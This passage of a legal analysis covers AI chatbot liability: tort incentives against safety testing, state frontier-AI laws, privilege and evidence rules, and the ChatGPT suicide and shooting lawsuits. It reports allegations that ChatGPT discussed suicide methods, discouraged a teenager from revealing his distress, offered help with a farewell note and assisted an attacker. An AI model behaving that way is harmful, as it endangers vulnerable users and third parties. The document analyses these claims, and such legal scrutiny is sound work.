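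Suppose 1,500 of a million weekly users, or 0.15%, are planning suicide. Larkin's detector catches 90% of them, which is 1,350 people, and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, which is about 4,990. A flagged user would then have a 21% chance of being at risk. That is nowhere near the practical certainty that a finding of intent requires. But it is easily enough to justify a cheap precaution, such as showing the number of a crisis line, so a court could find Larkin negligent for doing nothing. (What a company must do about a flagged account that may endanger other people is a separate question.)

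Lines's complaint goes further, citing the detection system as proof that OpenAI could have intervened. It alleges that the system scores every message for risk in real time and can trigger a response when a score passes a threshold. If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that intervention was technically impossible. But only Lines's logs can show what scores his own messages received and whether anyone saw them.

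### The incentive not to test

A company that tests its model may learn something that later counts against it in court, so chatbot makers have an incentive not to test. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, made a similar point about chemical manufacturers in 1997, arguing that American tort law rewarded them for staying ignorant because victims can rarely prove what nobody has studied.

Larkin's chatbot causes an expected $20 million of harm a year, and a $5 million fix would prevent half of it. Suppose testing costs $1 million a year and is the only way anyone would learn of the danger. Many families never sue or can't prove their case, so families as a group recover only a fifth of their losses. If Larkin knows of the danger and does nothing, it also pays punitive damages of three times the compensation.

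| Larkin's choice | Testing and fixing | Payments to families | Total cost to Larkin | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0 | $4m | $4m | $20m |
| Test and fix | $6m | $2m | $8m | $16m |
| Test and ignore the result | $1m | $16m | $17m | $21m |

The last column counts all the harm plus the cost of testing and fixing, whoever pays. That total is lowest if Larkin tests and fixes the fault, but Larkin saves $4 million by not testing. Once Larkin has tested, punitive damages give it a strong incentive to fix the fault, since ignoring the result is then by far its most expensive choice. But they also make testing less attractive in the first place.

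The doctrine of wilful blindness would solve only part of this problem. If courts awarded the same punitive damages against a company that refused to test, Larkin would be better off testing once it faced more than a one-in-three chance of such an award. But the *Global-Tech* rule would apply only to someone like the manager who suspected the danger and cancelled the study, not to a company whose staff never thought about suicidal users.

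Perrier would extend the idea to a company that skips the standard reliability checks on an AI system, since skipping them is also a choice. The proposal is more convincing for a cheap check that everyone in the industry runs than for an expensive study of rare events.

Ordinary negligence law already covers some of the gap. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field and must test its products. Failing to test can therefore be negligent in itself. In the Larkin example, though, testing would be the cheaper choice only if families recovered more than 60% of their losses, and a family without test results will find it harder to prove its case.

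Directors also have reason to review test results and monitoring logs, since shareholders may be able to sue them for failing to oversee safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. By analogy, the board of a chatbot company should probably receive regular reports on the model's safety. Any damages in such a case go to the company rather than to the people it hurt.

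Lawmakers could also require companies to test their models, or at least to publish how they test them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as generating evidence about AI risks while letting officials check what companies tell them.

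The governor of New York signed the final version of the state's equivalent, the RAISE Act, in March, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors must have no financial conflicts and must assess the company's internal controls, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Independent audits address the incentive problem most directly, because the company no longer decides alone whether anyone looks for problems.

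These laws will do little for the family suing Larkin. California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Even hundreds of separate suicides would not meet that definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the first break-ins by AI agents either. The penalty is also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If the law did require Larkin to test for harm to suicidal users, one maximum penalty would raise the cost of not testing from $4 million to $5 million, still well below the $8 million cost of testing and fixing.

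Where the laws do apply, they can help show when a company knew about an incident. A developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The report must give the date of the incident but need not include when the company discovered it, so it proves only that the company knew by the day it filed. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but this doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff from seeking the company's own copy in discovery.

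### When a company's own framework becomes the standard

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, but only California's attorney general can sue for it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise gives private plaintiffs no right to sue over a violation. Both laws preserve duties under other law, however, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and try to use the framework as evidence.

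California courts generally allow a company's own safety rules as evidence of negligence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules are evidence of what reasonable care requires. The rules don't settle the question, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, and if every lapse were automatically negligent, companies would write weaker rules. Virginia's courts have traditionally excluded private rules for much the same reason.

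A safety framework is most persuasive as evidence when it identifies the danger that caused the injury and prescribes a specific precaution, such as "no launch if more than 2% of replies in the crisis test are dangerous". A jury can't measure a company's conduct against a promise to "take safety seriously". California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its risks, whereas New York will require it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York wording should give plaintiffs more detail to use as evidence, though it may also encourage companies to promise less.

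California has a stronger rule for breaches of statutes. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, courts presume negligence if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim and caused the kind of injury that the law was meant to prevent. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might be able to use SB 53 in this way, but a family bereaved by suicide almost certainly couldn't.

A company can also take on a duty by promising to protect people. Under the rule on negligent undertakings, someone who offers a protective service must perform it carefully if carelessness would increase the danger or if people rely on the service. Lines makes such a claim against OpenAI. He would have to connect a specific promise to his injury, which is difficult if he never read the promise.

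OpenAI has made unusually specific promises since the GPT-4o update. In May 2025 it committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good. That October it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. If OpenAI again overruled testers who had concerns, a plaintiff could show that it had broken its own rule and already knew what harm might result. This would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than the same decision was in April 2025.

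Industry custom can support or weaken a claim. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". A plaintiff suing a company without one could quote that finding. A defendant might argue that none of its competitors tested for sycophancy. Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So a chatbot maker can't rely entirely on other companies' failure to test, or on full compliance with a framework that doesn't mention suicide.

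### Safety reviews by lawyers

Attorney–client privilege may limit which test records the family can get. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover a lawyer's questions to ordinary employees as well as to executives, but does not protect the underlying facts. Larkin could therefore withhold its lawyer's memo about the 14 dangerous replies, but emailing the replies to the lawyer would not make the replies themselves privileged.

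A company might try to protect a whole safety review from disclosure by having its law firm commission it. Capital One's lawyers did this when they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate a data breach at the bank. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because Mandiant already worked for the bank and would have written a similar report even without a lawsuit. A routine pre-launch test would probably be harder to protect, because it looks even more like ordinary business.

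Privilege also doesn't cover advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, DC, applied this exception to Meta. She found that its lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were ordinary legal discussions and that it had deleted no research.

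Some companies have argued for a separate privilege for honest self-criticism. The argument has merit, since the privilege would remove part of the incentive not to test, and California already protects the records of hospital committees that review doctors' mistakes. But a California appeals court refused to create a general self-criticism privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). The privilege would also keep the best evidence from injured people, though a legislature could limit this problem by protecting the reviewers' opinions and leaving the raw test results open to discovery.

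### Chat logs and retired models

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A California appeals court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable when it is probable or likely, not merely possible. Larkin would probably have to stop automatically deleting a user's logs once it learned that the user had died after talking to its chatbot about suicide.

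Preserving chat logs as evidence can conflict with privacy, because users expect a chat to disappear when they delete it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September. In an injury case, an order covering one account would usually be enough.

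The model itself is also evidence. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but a company can remove a model from an app without destroying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, so storage is a weak reason to delete them. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. To reproduce a conversation, experts need the system prompt, filters, settings and stored memories as well as the weights. SB 53 requires companies to preserve very little of this, though a company that redacts its published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years.

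In federal court, a judge can remedy the unfairness caused by lost electronic records, for example by letting the other side tell the jury about the loss. If a company destroyed the records to keep them from its opponent, Rule 37(e) also allows the judge to tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, or to decide the case against it. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, Google had let staff chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours. The judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

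California judges have similar powers, but the victim can't sue an opponent separately for damages for destroying evidence. Deliberately destroying evidence to keep it out of a case is also a crime there. These penalties reduce what a company gains by deleting evidence, much as the European presumption of a defect reduces what it gains by withholding evidence, but they don't apply when a company never ran the test.

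### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can tell a plaintiff that a test existed. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. If a protected report contributed to someone's dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. These reports could matter for punitive damages, because a company whose officers received a warning would find it much harder to claim that only junior staff knew.

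The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors before the bill passed. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that such late amendments weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The act protects reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, but it doesn't mention journalists or an injured family's lawyers.

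Larkin's tester would therefore get little help from SB 53 if she reported that the model encouraged suicidal users. She might instead rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. That law would protect her if she reasonably believed that Larkin was breaking a statute or regulation and reported it to an official or a manager. A company can sell a dangerous product without breaking any statute or regulation, so she would want to identify one that Larkin may be breaking before speaking up.

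### Later fixes as evidence

Lines's complaint also relies on OpenAI's October 2025 improvements. He returned to ChatGPT that month and asked it to speak as God, and the model replied that it couldn't "role-play or impersonate a divine being". His lawyers argue that OpenAI "had the tools" all along.

Federal Rule 407 would generally keep this argument from a jury. It bars using evidence of later safety measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can still use a later fix for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. If OpenAI claimed that nobody could have made GPT-4o behave more safely, the plaintiff could offer the update as evidence against that claim.

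California's exception for strict liability claims comes from *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The plaintiff blamed an accident on an aluminium gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to malleable iron. The California Supreme Court allowed evidence of the switch because the state's rule mentions only negligence and culpable conduct. The court also thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a fix out of court.

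Lines sued in a California state court, so he could use the October update to support his strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence. The judge would have to tell jurors to consider the update for the strict liability claims and ignore it for the negligence claim, which is hard to do. In the federal murder-suicide case before Judge Seeborg, Rule 407 would also apply to the product defect claims.

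Both rules apply only to measures taken after the injury. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after Lines's suicide attempt, so the withdrawal can't be used to prove negligence in a claim over that attempt. Someone hurt in 2026 could use it to show what OpenAI had learned, because the withdrawal came before their injury. Many federal courts also distinguish a fix from the investigation that led to it, so a jury may hear OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in April 2025 even if the judge excludes its list of promised improvements.

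## The ChatGPT suicide cases: from recklessness to intentional misconduct

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death is the fullest attempt so far to prove that an AI company chose the behaviour that harmed someone. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide at 16. They amended the complaint that October, and TIME reported that their lawyers described the change as a move from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. No court has tested the allegations in either complaint.

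According to the original *Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. His parents allege that over the following months ChatGPT answered his questions about methods, sometimes adding details of crisis services, and carried on after he uploaded photographs of injuries. They also allege that it discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were, and offered to help him write a farewell note. His mother found him on 11 April 2025, a few hours after his last conversation with it. (The sycophantic GPT-4o update came out two weeks later, so it can't have contributed.)

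### What the October complaint added

The *First Amended Complaint* makes the same seven claims as the August complaint and differs mainly in the facts it adds. The August version already alleged "deliberate design choices" and said that executives knew GPT-4o's emotional features would endanger minors.

| Subject | August 2025 | Added in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on self-harm | The Model Spec was contradictory because OpenAI wrote it in a hurry | OpenAI removed a rule requiring refusal in May 2024 and weakened its rules again in February 2025 |
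| Long conversations | OpenAI seemed to have tested GPT-4o with single questions | OpenAI admitted, on the day of the lawsuit, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| Conduct after the lawsuit | Nothing | OpenAI did not restore the old rule, and Altman announced that it would relax restrictions |

The August complaint mostly describes a danger that OpenAI accepted or left unfixed. The October complaint describes a written instruction to keep talking about suicide, which would be much better evidence that someone wanted the behaviour. It still wouldn't show that anyone wanted a user to die, and the family doesn't quite claim this. None of the seven claims requires an intention to injure, and the request for punitive damages is still based on "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. "Intentional misconduct" therefore describes the new evidence more than a new legal claim.

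The amended complaint also contains some inconsistencies that OpenAI can exploit. It keeps a passage from the August version alleging that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", but adds passages alleging that OpenAI had abolished the duty to refuse. It dates the abolition to May 2024 in one place and February 2025 in another. These may only be drafting errors, but a claim about a deliberate change depends on what changed and when.

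### The rules on self-harm

The family's argument starts with guidelines from July 2022. As reproduced in the complaint, these required ChatGPT to answer requests for "inappropriate content" with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". The self-harm category covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". This wording is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the family reads into it, because a user who writes that he is thinking of killing himself is not obviously asking for such content.

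OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. According to the complaint, OpenAI now told the model to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It also told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", and not to encourage or enable self-harm. The family calls these instructions an "unresolvable contradiction".

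As the family says, the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February 2025 does not list self-harm as disallowed content. It covers self-harm under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations", which the family presents as little more than a request for caution. But that section includes a flat prohibition: the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". An example shows the model declining to discuss methods and giving the number of a crisis line. Neither developers nor users can override this prohibition. The instruction never to change or quit the conversation is a lower-ranked default, so on paper the prohibition should take precedence if the two conflict. Several of the replies that the family describes would therefore have broken OpenAI's own policy.

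The family has better evidence in the examples OpenAI marked as violations. In one, a user says he might kill himself, and the model replies that it isn't a therapist, encourages him to find one and gives a crisis line. According to the amended complaint, a group of clinicians recommended a very similar response in September 2025, in which ChatGPT would explain that it isn't human and can't provide the support the user needs, then direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. Someone at OpenAI had evidently considered a brief referral and rejected it, which is good evidence that the company intended the model to keep talking.

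OpenAI may have had a good reason for this. A curt refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling more alone, and the policy's recommended reply expresses sympathy and lists two crisis services. The family alleges that the real motive was to keep users engaged, but nobody can tell from the published text whether this is true. The policy's drafts and the comments of the people who approved them would be much more informative.

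It is also unclear how far the policy affected Adam's conversations. The complaint says OpenAI "programmed" ChatGPT with these rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes them as guidelines for researchers and the people who train the model, and says only that the company would explore whether models could learn from the text directly. The family points out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the February revision. The timing suggests that the revision contributed, but his worsening condition could also explain the increase, and the revision may not have reached the model by then. OpenAI's training records should show whether it had.

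If the family proves its account of these changes, it will have shown that the company intended the model's behaviour. To show recklessness about the deaths, it also needs evidence that the people who approved the February version knew the previous one was hurting users. The complaint alleges that internal reports showed a sharp rise in crisis conversations after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", which means the family believes this but has no direct knowledge of it.

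### Shortened safety testing

The family alleges that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Months of planned testing allegedly shrank to a week. The complaint quotes an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

This would support recklessness if Altman knew that users would be in serious danger without the missing tests, and negligence if he carelessly assumed that a week was enough. OpenAI's best answer may be that, according to the complaint itself, the team that called the testing "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks. Another month of testing for, say, biological weapons risks would probably not have revealed how the model talks to a depressed teenager. Adam also died 11 months after the launch, which makes the hurried launch less important but gave OpenAI a long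 time to find the fault.

The kind of test probably matters more than the time spent on it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* mentions "longstanding baseline safety metrics for suicide and self-harm", so the company did test for this. But according to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions about self-harm instructions and only 73.5% on tests that ran over several messages. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025, with its documentation for GPT-5. If it had never run the longer test before then, it had failed to test the chatbot the way people use it, which suggests negligence. If staff had a similar result while Adam was alive, the family would have a much stronger case for recklessness.

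On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said it had "learned over time" that safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, which doesn't establish when it knew. The amended complaint relies heavily on this admission but calls the explanation "a distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule. Both faults could have existed, but removing a rule suggests a deliberate choice about the model's behaviour, whereas failing to fix a weakness suggests recklessness or negligence.

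### Flags on Adam's messages

According to the August complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16. Unlike an estimate about all users, these records concern one identifiable person, as the narrow view of substantial certainty requires.

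In the earlier example of Larkin's detector, a flagged user had only a 21% chance of being at risk. Repeated flags can be much stronger evidence. That detector is 180 times as likely to flag someone who is planning suicide as someone who isn't (90% ÷ 0.5%). If a second flag were independent of the first, the odds would become:

odds after two flags = (1,350 ÷ 4,990) × 180 ≈ 49 to 1

That is a 98% chance. Real flags on one account aren't independent, because a student writing a novel about suicide might set off the detector every day. Even so, hundreds of flags over four months would justify having a person review the account.

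The complaint doesn't identify anyone at OpenAI who looked at the flags. If nobody did, the flags support a claim of negligence, because OpenAI had a system for recognising danger and allegedly did nothing with the results. They would support a claim of recklessness if managers knew what such flags usually meant and decided that nobody would review them. The family could seriously argue for intent only if an employee had read Adam's conversations, realised that he was practically certain to die and left the chatbot running.

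OpenAI may dispute the figures too. The family produced them at the start of the case, so its lawyers may have obtained them by running Adam's messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the figures would show what the tool could detect, not what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. By the family's account, the last photograph Adam sent scored 0% for self-harm risk. That score weakens the argument that OpenAI knew what was happening that night, but supports the claim that its safeguards were defective.

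### Blocking for copyright but not for self-harm

ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of copyrighted books, and it refused to make Adam a picture of a public figure. The family argues from these refusals that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations and chose not to use it when users discussed suicide. If true, this would mainly show that a safer design was feasible, which matters to the design-defect claim. It would support a finding of recklessness if someone had proposed a similar block for self-harm and a manager had rejected it despite knowing the danger.

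The comparison with copyright is inexact. In the complaint's copyright examples, ChatGPT declined a single request without ending the conversation. The February 2025 Model Spec gives its rules on copyright and self-harm the same rank, so OpenAI's written policy called for refusals in both areas. Software can also recognise a famous text more easily than a person's intentions, and refusing to supply a song lyric endangers nobody. These are decent reasons not to cut off every conversation about suicide, but they don't explain why ChatGPT would answer questions about methods, if it did.

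### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, and NBC News and TechCrunch reported the main points. The company said Adam's death was devastating but ChatGPT had not caused it. According to OpenAI, the full chat history shows that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The referrals make it hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to die. But they also suggest that the model repeatedly responded to signs of danger, and they may seem few compared with the 1,275 mentions of suicide that the family attributes to ChatGPT. A jury would need to see where the referrals came in the conversations, because a crisis number is much less protective if the model then answers a question about methods than if it refuses.

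OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and banned users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. The New York Times had reported that Adam sometimes got past refusals with a cover story, an idea ChatGPT had given him. The terms are probably a weak defence on their own, since minors in California can cancel most contracts and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse. The complaint quotes Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". But Adam's conduct could reduce the damages, because the California Supreme Court held in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) that juries can divide responsibility between the parties even under strict liability.

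OpenAI said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The complaint partly supports OpenAI's account, because it quotes Adam as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

The company also invoked Section 230, the statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. ChatGPT generated the replies, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court that they came from Adam or other people. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute might not protect text generated by AI.

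The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act, and had no explanation for the last hours of his life. His point about the last hours is stronger, because 100 earlier referrals wouldn't excuse what the model allegedly wrote on the final night. His point about programming assumes that the model's replies followed OpenAI's instructions, which the family has to prove.

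### Whether ChatGPT caused the death

The family must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death. In California, conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI can point to his long history of suicidal thoughts. The family's best evidence in response may be a single exchange. Adam allegedly wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would try to stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. If a jury believes that his parents would have seen the sign and got help, the family can connect ChatGPT's response to a lost chance of rescue.

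OpenAI will probably also argue that suicide is the person's own act and breaks the chain of causation. The company's state of mind could matter here too. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a man had died by suicide after the defendants allegedly threatened and humiliated him. A California appeals court distinguished two situations:

- If the defendant was merely negligent, it is liable only if it caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide.
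- If the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress and succeeded, it is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person could have resisted.

A finding of intent could therefore help the family prove causation as well as win punitive damages. But *Tate* requires an intention to cause serious distress or suffering, while the family alleges that OpenAI wanted Adam to be engaged and dependent. Even the October theory may not qualify for the easier causation rule.

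Another obstacle is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. Courts usually impose that duty on hospitals and others with a special responsibility for a patient. The Raines can reply that they are suing over what ChatGPT did, not just over OpenAI's failure to rescue their son. This reply fails if a jury decides that ChatGPT only listened and gave crisis numbers, but it is much stronger if ChatGPT encouraged him.

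### The coordinated cases

The Raine case is now part of proceeding 5431 in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported combining the cases. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, the Connecticut woman whose son killed her. The order of 3 February halted new discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over, but the parties still had to try in good faith to settle their existing discovery disputes.

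Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked for coordination in November 2025, when there were eight cases, five of them over deaths. They argued that all eight concerned GPT-4o and raised the same questions about its design. They expected to question at least 20 OpenAI witnesses and 15 experts under oath. OpenAI benefits from coordination because it can make each argument once. The families can share the cost of discovery, but the Raines, who sued first, may have to wait for the others.

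The plaintiffs mostly claim strict liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. Four families also claim negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can establish negligence. They rely on section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, also rely on section 192(b), which covers involuntary manslaughter.

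Section 401(a) is an odd basis for a negligence claim because it requires deliberate conduct. ChatGPT can't commit a crime, so the families must find a person whose deliberate act counts as OpenAI's, and a general decision to keep suicidal users talking may not be enough. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a 19-year-old shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. A California appeals court rejected his parents' use of the same statute, partly because the defendants had not intended his suicide or directly taken part in it. The families can argue that a chatbot replies to one person about his own plans, whereas a record plays the same words to everyone. That makes ChatGPT's part more direct, but the families would still have to identify a person who meant to encourage the death.

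The manslaughter claim requires less proof about OpenAI's state of mind, although it sounds like the more serious accusation. Under section 192(b), a person can be guilty of manslaughter for causing a death through a lawful act done "without due caution and circumspection". Courts treat this as criminal negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary negligence. The Shamblins would still have to prove that someone at OpenAI was that careless, or persuade the court to judge the company's conduct as a whole.

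More families sued during 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Bernard and Hendrix list the four plaintiffs who sued in October: James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib. In the headline of its announcement of three of these suits, Tech Justice Law (2026) accused OpenAI of negligence and did not mention intent.

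Mathias was 15 and lived in Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and helped him schedule posts to appear after he died.

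Mathias's case differs from Adam's because he died later, in April 2026. By then OpenAI had been defending the Raine suit for eight months, had published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It could hardly say that a teenager's suicide was unforeseeable. But its lawyers can point to the precautions it had added. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra care over suicide and self-harm for users who say at sign-up that they are under 18. So the family's lawyers will need to find out what age Mathias's account showed, which model he used and whether those protections were on. If they were on and failed, the lawyers will also need to find out whether OpenAI already knew they could fail in this way.

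The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal. Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing it. OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would defeat the strict liability claims.

### *Lyons v. OpenAI*

*Lyons v. OpenAI*, the murder-suicide case, is in federal court before Judge Richard Seeborg. The plaintiff is the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother. Her estate is suing separately in the state proceeding. OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state litigation. A federal court can sometimes defer to a similar state case under the *Colorado River* doctrine. Seeborg refused in April 2026 because there was "doubt" that the state cases would resolve the federal one, Courthouse News reported.

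The refusal gives plaintiffs a second route to OpenAI's internal records, before a judge who is not bound by the state court's timetable. It also means two juries may eventually consider the same conversations. They could reach different results without contradicting each other, because OpenAI's defences don't apply equally to both estates. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT and is responsible for his own acts. Those arguments are much weaker against his mother's estate, which says she never used ChatGPT.

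## Claims that require proof of knowledge: users' crimes and false statements

Suzanne Adams's estate has to explain why OpenAI should be liable for a killing that someone else carried out. Anyone who sues a chatbot company because a user attacked, stalked or threatened them faces the same problem. Much depends on what the company knew. A company has general knowledge if it knows that some users will misuse its model, and specific knowledge if it knows that a particular user is dangerous. Every large chatbot company has general knowledge, because a few of its millions of users will commit violent crimes whatever the chatbot tells them.

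Specific knowledge matters more because it lets the company direct a precaution at the right person. Suppose Larkin has ten million users, one of whom will kill eight people this year. At $10 million per death, the loss is $80 million. If a report to the police would stop the attack half the time, it is worth $40 million, but only if it identifies the attacker.

| What Larkin knows about a user | Chance that this user is the attacker | Expected benefit of a report |
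|---|---|---|
| Only that they use the chatbot | 1 in 10 million | $4 |
| A filter flagged them and 1,999 others, including the attacker | 1 in 2,000 | $20,000 |
| Staff read their chats and recommended a report, as they did for 49 others, including the attacker | 1 in 50 | $800,000 |

Reporting a user also does harm. A police visit frightens an innocent person and occasionally goes badly wrong, and other users may stop confiding in the chatbot. Those harms easily outweigh an expected benefit of $4, but Larkin would need a good reason to stay silent when it is $800,000. Even then, 49 of the 50 users would be harmless, so Larkin's knowledge would fall far short of the practical certainty needed for intent.

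### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded others. The widow of one victim and several survivors have sued OpenAI in federal court. One survivor also named more than a dozen affiliated companies as defendants, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

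Elizabeth Mall, a bystander whom the gunman shot, alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that ChatGPT discussed mass shootings and the campus with him and answered his practical questions. She says OpenAI "knew or should have known" that ChatGPT could give advice on committing crimes, which is a claim about ChatGPT in general rather than about this gunman. She also faults OpenAI for failing to flag or report the conversations, which suggests that no employee had read them.

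Mall quotes OpenAI's public description of its review process. When OpenAI's systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team reads the conversations and can ban the account. If the team finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may tell the police. But OpenAI published this description in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it is weak evidence of what the company was doing at the time. In discovery, Mall's lawyers will want to know whether the process existed then and, if so, why these conversations never reached the team.

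According to Law360's summary, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If nobody read the chats, OpenAI probably had no actual knowledge of his plans. But that lack of knowledge doesn't fully answer a negligence claim, because a jury could still decide that a reasonable company would have noticed.

### *Doe v. OpenAI*

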